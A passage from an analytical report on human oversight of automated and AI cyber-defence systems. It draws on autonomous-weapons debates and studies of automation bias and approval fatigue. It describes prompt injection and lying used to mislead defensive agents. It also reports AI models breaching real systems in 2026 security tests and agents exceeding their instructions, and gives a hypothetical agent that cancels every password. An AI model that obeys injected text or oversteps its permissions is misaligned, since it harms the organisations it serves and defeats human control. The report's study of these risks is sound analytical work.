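### Provoked and misled defences

Attackers can also trigger a defensive action on purpose, and they gain more by doing so when the action is more disruptive. Many systems freeze an account after several wrong passwords, so somebody who knows the employees' usernames may be able to lock them out. Similarly, an intruder who can't encrypt a hospital's server might make harmless activity on it look like ransomware, so that the hospital's own software disconnects the server.

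False alarms can also make a real attack easier. Axelsson recalls advice from 1948 that an intruder should try to get past a building's electronic alarm during normal working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react. An attacker could similarly trigger an automated defence repeatedly until its owner switched it off, and then break in.

Other attackers might want the defence to do nothing. Some detectors learn what is normal on a network and flag anything unusual. Axelsson points out that an attacker can gradually train such a system to accept malicious behaviour, for instance by renaming a few more files every night until renaming a large number looks normal.

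Attackers can also mislead AI agents through the text the agents read. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text, hoping that the AI model will follow them. Defensive agents are exposed to this because they read things that attackers can write, such as emails, file names and log entries. Attackers may also succeed by simply lying. If an agent treats a chat message about an early migration as evidence that the renaming is harmless, an intruder with a stolen chat account can send that message.

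*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), official guidance that covers agents of all kinds, lists an increased attack surface, meaning more places where an attacker can try to get in, among its security considerations. Information Security Buzz reports that Britain's NCSC has warned of prompt injection, impersonation, misuse of an agent's privileges and failures that spread from one system to another.

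There is little measured evidence of how often such tricks work against defensive agents on real networks. The 2025 espionage campaign showed that attackers can mislead a capable model about its situation, but they were using that model, Claude, to attack rather than defend. Axelsson cites a much older test, run for DARPA, in which detection rates fell sharply on attacks the software hadn't seen before. That test measured whether the software missed attacks, and nobody was trying to provoke a harmful response.

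An adversary also makes the arithmetic at the start less reliable. A detector that catches 99% of attacks in a test will catch 99% of real attacks only if real attackers use the same mix of techniques as the test. If they discover a technique from the missed 1% and use it every time, the detector may catch none of them. Attackers can also raise the false alarm rate by producing harmless sessions designed to look malicious, and testing on ordinary traffic measures neither effect.

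### Agents that exceed their instructions

According to Martin, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC issued interim advice on AI agents in August, after several incidents of unsanctioned or unintended activity.

Those evaluations make it unwise to assume that an agent will stay within limits just because someone told it to, though they don't show how often an agent defending a network would exceed its instructions. Suppose a company tells its agent to keep one intruder out of one server. The agent might misjudge the evidence and isolate the wrong server, which is an error within its task. It would be exceeding its instructions if it cancelled every employee's password because one of them could be stolen.

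Such an action might stop the attack, so a measure that counted only blocked intrusions would record it as a success. How far the damage spreads depends on the agent's permissions. Defensive agents need some powerful permissions to contain attacks, but the NCSC is particularly concerned about organisations that give agents unnecessary ones.

### The cost of doing nothing

These failures have to be weighed against the attacks that would succeed if nobody acted. Steinhauer compares the disruption from patching to closing a bridge to repair a crack. The closure hurts drivers, but a collapse would hurt them more.

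In the opening example, the software isolates about ten innocent users for each attacker it stops. If each mistaken isolation costs the company $500 in lost work, stopping one attacker costs about $5,000. That is worthwhile if the attacker would otherwise have done $100,000 of damage, so the policy can be right even though about nine in ten isolations are mistakes. The average cost can be misleading, though, because one of the hundred mistaken isolations might cut off a server that a hospital's wards depend on. A sensible company would tolerate far fewer mistakes with that server than with ordinary laptops.

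Automated defences can also do too little. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) reports that protective software had already marked as mitigated 51% of the computers that live scans found to be infected. Those computers may be more dangerous than ones with an open alert, because staff have been told the problem is over.

People make many of the same errors as software. People wrote the faulty CrowdStrike rules and applied the patches at Bank of America. An analyst with the same error rates as the detector in the opening example would also isolate about 100 innocent users, but at ten minutes per alert, getting through all 110 alerts would take more than 18 hours. After a few angry phone calls, the analyst might realise that something was wrong and stop, whereas software could isolate all 110 users before the first call came in.

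The slower pace also helps attackers. If the alerts arrived together and the analyst took them in random order, an attacker would stay connected for about nine hours on average. Few companies could accept that, because intruders now spread so fast.

Software can also make the same mistake in many places at once. Analysts at a thousand companies will misjudge different alerts on different days, so most of the companies will be working normally at any given time. But if all the companies install the same AI model and it mistakes a harmless new Windows update for malware, they may all disconnect their computers on the same morning. The model could make fewer mistakes per year than the analysts and still cause a much larger disaster.

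## What makes human control meaningful?

Requiring a person to approve what the software does can guard against such mistakes, but an analyst who clicks "approve" on every request only adds delay. That analyst lacks what people who study automated systems call "meaningful human control", a term that comes from a debate about weapons.

### Weapons that choose their targets

In a 2011 doctrine paper on unmanned aircraft, the British defence ministry said that once a drone could search for a type of target and report what it found, letting it fire without human approval would take "only a small technical step" and could be legal. Meanwhile, ministers were assuring Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 argued that this assurance meant little until the government defined control. The paper popularised the term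 "meaningful human control".

The group Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack. Planners would need to know about the target area, why the system had proposed the target and the likely effects of the attack. A person would have to start the attack with a deliberate action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome. The group thought that setting a mission's limits beforehand was not enough, because nobody was proposing a weapon without limits.

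Two months later, a minister told the House of Commons that a few defensive weapons could already run in an automatic mode, but that a person always set the parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). He meant this as reassurance, but Article 36 had just called that kind of control insufficient. Article 36 (2015) later stated its minimum more bluntly, saying that control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

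As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon, over its critical functions or over each attack. A security company's promise of "human control" is similarly unclear. It could mean that customers control which product they install, which kinds of action it may take, or each account freeze.

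### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply the missing theory of such control. They drew on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it could respond to reasons and was their own. A severe phobia can stop people from acting on reasons they accept, and brainwashing makes them act on someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

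One proposed condition for meaningful human control is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by asking what the system would do in different circumstances. For example, an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies did well. Then somebody looked at how it worked and found that it was detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

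For software that freezes accounts, the test comes to three questions:

- If no attacker were using the account, would the software leave it alone?
- If an attacker were using it, would the software freeze it?
- If the company had a stronger reason to keep the account running, would the software hold back?

Software that froze every account active at 3 a.m. might seem to work very well for a year, until the first overnight migration, when it would lock out the staff doing the work. Success at recognising attackers is also less reassuring than it seems, because when attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can cut off more innocent users than attackers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the required reliability depends on the system's purpose, so somebody still has to decide how many mistaken freezes are acceptable.

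*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains that tracking depends less on who operates the machine than on whether its behaviour changes with people's reasons. Engineers usually mean something more direct than this by control.

The other condition, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink and drive.

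### Two ways to freeze an account

Suppose software asks an analyst for permission to freeze an account that is renaming files. The request shows the account's name and a risk score of 94 out of 100. The analyst doesn't know what the account is for, has approved the last three hundred requests, and has forty more waiting.

This arrangement fails the tracking condition, because the analyst would have clicked the same button if the account had been running an approved migration. It also fails the tracing condition, because the analyst doesn't know what produces the score, and the engineers who do know assume that the customer's analyst checks each case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap in the military, where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

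Now suppose that the head of security and the managers of the company's main systems wrote a rule a month earlier. The software may freeze an ordinary account for thirty minutes if the account renames more than 500 files in a minute and the calendar lists no planned work. If payroll or another critical service depends on the account, the software must call the manager on duty instead. They tested the rule on a year of old logs, so they know roughly how often it will be wrong. The head of security signed the rule, expecting to have to defend it.

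The software may freeze an account under this rule while everyone is asleep, but the freeze still responds to the company's reasons for stopping ransomware and for keeping payroll running, and it can be traced to someone who understands it. However, if an engineer starts the migration a day early, the software will stop it, because the people who wrote the rule didn't provide for that case. The thirty-minute limit keeps the harm from that mistake fairly small.

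Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that a company can't achieve tracing by arbitrarily naming somebody as responsible. The person needs suitable training and a practical way to act on the responsibility.

Kozlovski is mainly concerned that people's reasons may not favour a single answer. If ransomware is running under the account that sends laboratory results to a hospital's wards, freezing the account may harm patients tonight, but leaving it alone may harm more of them next week. Two competent managers could disagree about what to do without either making a mistake. Software that tracks their reasons more closely can't resolve that disagreement, so somebody has to choose, preferably before an attack happens.

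Meaningful control doesn't guarantee good decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon may have full control of it. Similarly, a company could have full control of its software while knowing that it locked out a hundred innocent people a day and not caring.

### The reviewer's dilemma

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US national security publication, argued in May 2026 that giving the analyst behind an approval button more time and information leads to a dilemma. Reviewers who redo the AI's work defeat much of the purpose of using AI, while those who don't serve little of their own purpose and still delay the organisation.

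One of the article's examples doesn't involve AI. Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access to sensitive systems, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter changes that engineers in China had prepared for government cloud systems. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often didn't understand what they were entering, so the engineers were making the decisions even though an American was in the loop.

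Checking work often takes far less time than doing it, which offers a way out of the dilemma. An agent might search a dozen logs before concluding that ransomware is renaming files, while a reviewer could test that conclusion by trying to open two of the files. If the agent needs one minute for an analysis that would take a person 30, a ten-minute check still saves the team 19 minutes. The team would save no time only if the check took 29 minutes or more.

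A reviewer can also check only the part that the machine is likely to get wrong. For example, a phone call to the engineer in charge of the migration could overturn the agent's whole analysis, no matter how many logs the agent has read.

Even a glance can help. The Cipher Brief acknowledges that a "sanity check" catches obvious errors, and that reviewers' corrections can improve the AI. An analyst who saw a request to isolate 400 computers just after a Windows update would probably stop and ask why. But the analyst wouldn't notice at a glance that freezing one ordinary account was a mistake, or that an intruder had carefully made harmless activity look like ransomware.

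Spot checks avoid the delay if reviewers do them after the software has acted. They don't help the employee who has already lost access, but they can reveal that the software is making too many mistakes. Suppose a reviewer examines 20 randomly chosen freezes a week and recognises every mistake among them. If 5% of freezes are mistaken, the reviewer has a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95²⁰). If 1% are mistaken, the chance is only 18%. Spot checks therefore work better for common, minor mistakes than for rare, disastrous ones.

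So the two options in the dilemma aren't the only ones. The article nearly concedes this when it says the right amount of checking will almost always depend on the situation. The dilemma is real when even the shortest useful check takes longer than the attack allows, as it would against an intruder who spreads in 27 seconds. For such cases, the article sensibly advises organisations to slow the system down or narrow its task until a person can really review it, or else to admit that the machine is deciding and design the controls accordingly.

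### Does the person have to be there?

The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The best reason for this is that circumstances change. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Amoroso and Tamburrini use this argument against the Dutch government's view that commanders can exercise enough control while planning. Their example is Israel's Harpy, a munition that can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar. In that time, the enemy may move a radar next to a school. A hospital's list of critical machines goes out of date in a similar way, as when staff move the prescription system to a server that isn't on the list.

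Having a person present adds less control when that person has only seconds to act and sees only what the machine displays. Some writers therefore look for control at an earlier stage. The military scholar Roorda argued that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures keep control even if nobody is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control in advance, but doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand autonomous weapons.

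Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders write "advance control directives" for machines that act too fast, too slowly or in too great a number for people to follow. These would resemble advance care directives, in which people state what medical treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would first have to work with the system in simulations, exercises and trials. Devitt suggests slowing down fast systems, such as cyber countermeasures, in simulation so that people can work through every decision. A security team could replay an intrusion in which an AI agent tried a new route after 29 seconds, and spend ten minutes discussing how the defence should respond to each move.

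The medical comparison fits network defence better than war. Unlike patients, who decide about their own bodies, commanders decide what happens to other people. A company that lets software disconnect its own servers is somewhere in between, because it bears much of the loss itself but also exposes customers who have not agreed to the risk.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, suggest that people may only be able to exercise control in advance when a system has to respond very fast or when there are too many systems to supervise. They add that the plan made in advance has to allow for the moral and legal complications that could arise, which is difficult.

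Amoroso and Tamburrini are more sceptical. They use the term "boxed autonomy" for a machine that acts freely within preset limits, and accept it only if the limits on space and time are tight enough that each choice of target can reliably be traced to a person. One version of Britain's Brimstone missile could search for targets inside a box that an operator had marked out. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan didn't allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target by laser. By Amoroso and Tamburrini's standard, permission to "freeze any compromised account tonight" is far too loose. The thirty-minute rule comes much closer to meeting it, although engineers would still have to make sure the software couldn't break the rule.

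Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), doubts that either kind of control can work for AI weapons. She rejects the assumption that people simply use technology as a tool, because it also shapes how they think and what choices they notice. She describes three limits on operators:

- **Cognitive.** People working with computers tend to fall back on quick, automatic reasoning and to trust the machine's answer.
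- **Epistemic.** The system reduces the world to data and finds patterns in ways that people can't readily follow, so they may not recognise when they should object.
- **Temporal.** The system acts faster than people can deliberate, and its recommendations create a sense of urgency.

Schwarz allows that training might help with the first of these, but frequent software updates make it hard for operators to form a reliable idea of how the system behaves. She fears that people who keep deferring to machines will gradually lose their capacity for moral judgement. She still considers meaningful human control useful as a legal concept, since it can secure some minimum of human involvement.

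Part of her argument depends on the fact that weapons kill. She wants killing to remain troubling for the person who does it, but nobody needs to feel that way about freezing an account for half an hour. Her point about updates applies fully to security products, and it also counts against advance control. A company may test its rule with one version of a detector in March and be running a different version by June. The head of security would then be answering for a system that nobody had tested. Retesting after each update would help, but it would also delay the updates that protect against new attacks.

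### Different control for different actions

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single kind of control suits every weapon. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey to distinguish five levels of control, which translate fairly easily to the file server.

| Control over a weapon | Control over isolating a server |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | An analyst finds the infected server and isolates it |
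| A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Software lists three suspect servers and the analyst picks one |
| A program selects the target and a person must approve | Software asks permission to isolate one server |
| A program selects and attacks, but a person can veto | Software isolates the server unless the analyst objects |
| A program acts on its own once activated | Software isolates the server and the analyst finds out later |

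The proposal would require one of the two strictest levels of human control by default. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses, depending on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how predictable it is. For example, a human veto might be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles. The proposal rules out the last level except in tightly restricted cases.

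Isolating a server is more like shooting down a missile than bombing a building, because it is defensive and urgent, and it affects equipment directly and people only indirectly. By these criteria, a human veto would be enough for many containment actions. People would need closer control when an agent chooses its own steps rather than following a fixed rule, or when hospital wards rely on the server.

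The strict default of waiting for human approval suits cyber defence less well than it suits weapons. A weapon that waits usually leaves the people in front of it safer, but a network defence that waits lets ransomware keep encrypting files, perhaps until morning if nobody is on duty.

### Software that only gives advice

A person can lose control even when the software has no power to act. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) extend the requirement of meaningful human control to systems that only advise. In one of their cases, AI helps to detect a nuclear attack. A missile typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch, so a faster warning should give leaders more time to think. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so leaders would have to verify the warning, which might use up all the time the AI had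 saved.

In their other case, the time pressure came from within the organisation. They draw on reports by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* about AI systems that Israel's military allegedly used to propose bombing targets in Gaza. One anonymous source described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. Another complained that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. According to the reports, about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong.

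A security manager who rewards analysts for closing alerts quickly could create the same kind of pressure, though with far less at stake. Amoroso and colleagues also note that operators who wrongly overrule the AI can expect personal blame, while those who follow its bad advice can blame the AI. As a result, an AI's verdict of "false positive" may become final in practice, even though the analyst is free to reject it. The researchers recommend displays that slow people down before high-stakes decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities, and training that encourages scepticism. Experiments could measure how often supervisors actually catch a machine's mistakes.

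### What changes on a network

The debate over autonomous weapons focuses on control before an attack because nobody can undo a death. Many defensive actions on a network can be undone, so people can still exercise control after the machine has acted. An employee who can phone a help desk and get a frozen account back in five minutes is better protected than one whose freeze a tired analyst approved. This works only if somebody notices the mistake and has the power to reverse it at the time.

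Amoroso and Tamburrini's argument from human dignity also mostly doesn't apply to cyber defence. They hold that machines shouldn't make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies or property in war. Extending the rule on property to networks would be too strict, because software has for decades deleted infected attachments without asking anyone. The argument does apply when disconnecting a server could endanger a patient.

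Defenders also have an advantage over armies because they own the systems they defend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that separate lanes could keep self-driving cars away from cyclists they can't handle safely. Similarly, a company can block its defensive software from acting on critical accounts, so that the software never makes the hardest decisions.

Purely nominal control is a danger in both fields. Boardman and McNeish warn that an organisation may include people mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb the blame. They list six aspects of real control, which cover a person's freedom to choose, time, understanding and ability to predict and change what the system does. Tracing also requires that somebody be able to answer for the result. These ideas suggest five tests for anyone who supposedly controls a defensive action, whether an analyst on duty or the author of a standing rule.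 Doing well on one test can't make up for failing another, since an expert with two seconds to decide is little better than a novice.

1. **Knowledge.** Can the person explain what the software reacts to, how often it is wrong, and what depends on the account or machine?
2. **Time.** Does the person have time for at least one check that could change the decision? The author of a rule needs that time before the rule takes effect.
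3. **Ability to intervene.** Can the person stop, change or reverse the action with the tools available at that hour?
4. **Authority.** May the person refuse or undo the action without waking a superior, and without being punished for a reasonable refusal?
5. **Answerability.** Did the person know beforehand that they would have to justify the decision, and can they do so from what they knew at the time? Legal liability is a separate matter, and may fall on somebody else.

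## Do human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes?

Supervisors can't catch mistakes that they have no time to look for. Suppose an AI system proposes 600 defensive actions an hour across a large network, and a proper check of each one takes four minutes. That adds up to 2,400 minutes of checking every hour, enough to occupy 40 reviewers without a break. If the organisation has only four reviewers, each of them has to handle 150 actions an hour:

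time per decision = reviewers × 60 minutes / actions per hour = 4 × 60 / 600 = 0.4 minutes, or 24 seconds

An analyst can read a request in 24 seconds and perhaps look up the account, but can't phone the engineer in charge of a migration in that time. If the four reviewers took four minutes per action, they would get through 60 actions an hour and the queue would grow by 540. After an eight-hour shift, 4,320 actions would be waiting, many of them meant to contain attacks that had already finished.

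Even reviewers with enough time can fail in two well-known ways. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. The other is loss of vigilance, which means missing rare events after a long, uneventful stretch of monitoring. A reviewer with automation bias may study a case and still side with the machine, while one who has lost vigilance may hardly look at it. Both click "approve", so the two failures are hard to tell apart from outside.

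### Accepting wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task in which an AI system gave advice. To isolate automation bias, the researchers looked only at easy cases in which the AI was wrong. After adjusting for factors such as people's background in AI and their scores in practice rounds, they estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The difference may be due to military training or to the kind of person who gets into West Point. Both rates would probably be higher on difficult cases, where people have less reason to trust their own judgement.

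Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested security analysts with and without an AI agent made by Microsoft, where he works. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or opening malware. Each of 167 professional analysts judged 25 real emails. One group worked without the AI. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, and knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. A third received the emails in the AI's order of priority without knowing that an AI was involved.

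The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono introduced some by reversing its verdict on a few emails and attaching a plausible false explanation to each. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email that the AI had supposedly marked as safe and one harmless email that it had supposedly marked as malicious. The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email.

| Email and AI verdict | Wrong without seeing the verdict | Wrong after seeing it |
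|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the AI agreed | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, and the AI agreed | 35% | 14% |
| Harmless, but the AI called it malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, but the AI called it harmless | 17% | 46% |

Only the second and fourth differences were statistically significant. Analysts who saw the AI wrongly clear a malicious email were almost three times as likely to miss it. Bono found no significant evidence that they accepted its "malicious" verdicts without checking them, but with just over 50 people in each group, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

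Trusting the "harmless" verdicts was partly reasonable, since the analysts knew that 95% of them were correct. Suppose the AI clears 100 emails, five of them malicious. At the trial's rates, analysts working without its verdicts would raise about 33 false alarms and miss about one of the five attacks. With the verdicts, they would raise about 13 false alarms and miss two or three attacks. Seeing the verdicts therefore prevents about 20 false alarms but leads to about 1.5 more missed attacks. That is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less harm than about 14 false alarms, which is doubtful when one phishing email can let in ransomware.

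Microsoft's product goes further and closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway, so their time is better spent on the emails it flags. Analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute when they reviewed only what the agent had flagged. But in his own trial, analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict still caught 54% of those attacks, and they would have caught none if the emails had been closed without review.

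### Analysts in working security centres

Studies of working security centres show more about how analysts use AI than about whether they catch its errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in the security operations centre of a large university, where most of the analysts were students. Two of the researchers joined as analysts and built an AI companion that gathered evidence on each alert and drafted a report. The companion could read the centre's systems but not change them, so its errors wasted time but did not disconnect anybody. Other analysts could use it during the last four months, and were told to treat its output as support for their own decisions, not as an authoritative judgement. In more than 90% of cases, they reused that output in the report that closed the ticket.

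That figure doesn't show how carefully the analysts checked, because they would reuse both correct reports and wrong ones whose errors they had missed. The centre's managers had also picked experienced analysts for the trial, and those analysts had chosen to use the tool.

The companion's reports became popular only once analysts could check them easily. The researchers laid out the evidence as an analyst would by hand, and added screenshots of the web pages the companion used. They estimate that its heaviest users spent 30–50% less time on each ticket, although this figure relies on analysts' own estimates of how long the manual work took.

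Banstola and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study by Singh and others of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help with interpreting technical records and with writing, and kept the decisions for themselves. Each asked about seven questions a month on average, so the models gave occasional help with work the analysts were already doing. An analyst who asks what a log entry means has already begun to think about the case, which may not be true of one who receives a finished verdict. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well people supervise a system that investigates every alert.

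Another study that Banstola and colleagues cite, with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, found that summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details. Omissions are especially hard for a reviewer to catch. If the summary of the file-server alert doesn't mention the change calendar, nothing on the screen prompts the analyst to check it. Interviews with 28 security professionals at 26 organisations found that many used language models but worried about their reliability and having to verify their answers.

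### Missing a rare danger

In security work, attention can easily lapse because most alerts are harmless. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automated triage, cites the breach of the US retailer Target as an attack where security products raised alerts, but these were missed among the harmless ones.

The largest recent experiment on this kind of lapse comes from programming. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asked users for permission before it ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the request.

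About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Loss of vigilance could explain the difference, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to approve things from the start.

Testers may also have been careless because they worked in an environment built for the study, where deleting a file would have had no consequences for them. An engineer working on a company's payroll database would probably be more cautious. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not what for, and some of the commands were very obviously dangerous. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands.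 It had an interest in that comparison, but the finding that so few people noticed the danger is hard to dismiss.

### Does a 97% approval rate mean careless review?

Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% it reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate alone can't prove it. If 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but stops, on average, only about one of the dangerous ones. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

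Telling the two reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so the planted commands are much stronger evidence of careless review than the approval rate.

Users can also supervise an agent without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

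The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* presents the increase in the same data as small, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit a rise from one turn in 20 to one in 11. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Not every interruption catches an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

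Data collected outside Anthropic also show that users often intervene. *SWE-chat* (2026), which examines real sessions with coding agents, found that Claude Code's users interrupted or objected to its work after about half of their prompts. Most of these were objections to something the agent had already done. Objecting afterwards is often good enough for a programmer, who can ask for a different version before anyone uses the code, but it is less useful when an automated defence has just taken a hospital's server offline.

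Programmers are also in an unusually good position to supervise because they chose the task, know what the result should look like, and are usually watching one project. A night-shift analyst, by contrast, may get requests about machines they have never heard of.

### One minute to stop a missile

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied air defence crews who had the authority to overrule a machine but little chance of using that authority well. In two of their 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and, about a week later, a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen.

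The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It sent a signal to check whether the jet was friendly and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. It knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but had not made this clear to the operators. The officer who made the decision was 22 and fresh out of training. Someone in that position could formally have refused to fire, but had almost no grounds for doing so.

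Afterwards, the army required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before firing. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system for years, said that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles leave too little time to ask. The extra approval made one kind of error less likely, but it also made Patriot much less useful against the missiles it was there to stop.

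Crews can also make fatal mistakes when the machine's information is correct. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and its old number now belonged to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier. The decision to fire came only four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

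The frigate *Sides* was nearby and had access to the same radar data, though it did not have Aegis. Its captain did not fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a fighter, so the data did not make the mistake inevitable. But the *Vincennes* was in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, and nobody senior on board checked the report of a descent against the display. Some analysts call this "under-trust" because the crew disregarded what the machine showed. Bode and Watts put more weight on the difficulty of working with such a complex system under stress.

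In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran, killing 176 people. By Iran's account, the operator tried to get authorisation but couldn't get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Requiring a superior's approval gives no protection when the operator can't reach the superior and can fire anyway.

Bode and Watts use these cases to derive three conditions for real control. Operators need to understand how the system reaches its decisions and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. Bode and Watts examined only disasters in detail, so we can't tell from their cases how often operators stop a wrong attack. Network defenders can at least reverse many of their actions, but an analyst with 24 seconds, a risk score and no list of the detector's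 known faults would be in much the same position as the Patriot crew.

### Time to check, but not the skill

A shortage of time doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty for Microsoft's digital escorts, the Americans who entered commands on US government cloud systems for engineers in China. ProPublica reported in 2025 that one contractor had about 50 escorts, who together handled hundreds of interactions a month with those engineers. Even 1,000 interactions would be only about 20 a month for each escort, though they may have had other work.

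The escorts could lack the technical skill to check the engineers' work. The contractor advertised the job at a starting wage of $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as "highly preferred". The engineer would briefly describe the task, and the escort would paste the commands into the government's system. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort said. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement, said the escorts would have no idea if a program called "fix_servers.sh" actually did something harmful.

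According to ProPublica, the Pentagon's IT agency said the foreign experts had no hands-on access and only advised authorised administrators. That was formally correct, but restricting access doesn't help when the administrators can't judge the advice. An analyst who can't follow an AI agent's reasoning would be in the same position.

The escorts had some value. Erickson said they provided "a recording and a witness", and they could end a session that looked suspicious. Microsoft said it trained them and had an additional internal review. The reporters did not establish that any engineer had misused the system, so it isn't known whether the escorts ever missed an attack.

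The Pentagon's response addressed the escorts' lack of skill as well as the engineers' nationality. ProPublica's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel* (2025) reports that new rules barred staff based in China, required escorts to be technically qualified in the system concerned, and made companies keep logs of every command. US guidelines already called for technically qualified escorts during maintenance work on government premises, but the requirement did not carry over when the work moved online.

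### Fewer and better questions

People review better when they have fewer questions to answer and each one matters. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of its requests to run a command, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. They reject some plans out of preference rather than because they found a mistake, but they are clearly reading them. A plan also shows what the agent is trying to achieve, which a single command may not. An analyst might similarly approve one plan to contain an intruder, with a list of the machines the agent may touch, instead of 40 separate steps.

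Software can also select which actions people review. If it passed on only one in ten of the 600 hourly actions, four reviewers working without breaks would have four minutes for each, and they would fall behind whenever several arrived together. No one would check the other 540, so people could catch a mistake only if the software had selected that action for review.

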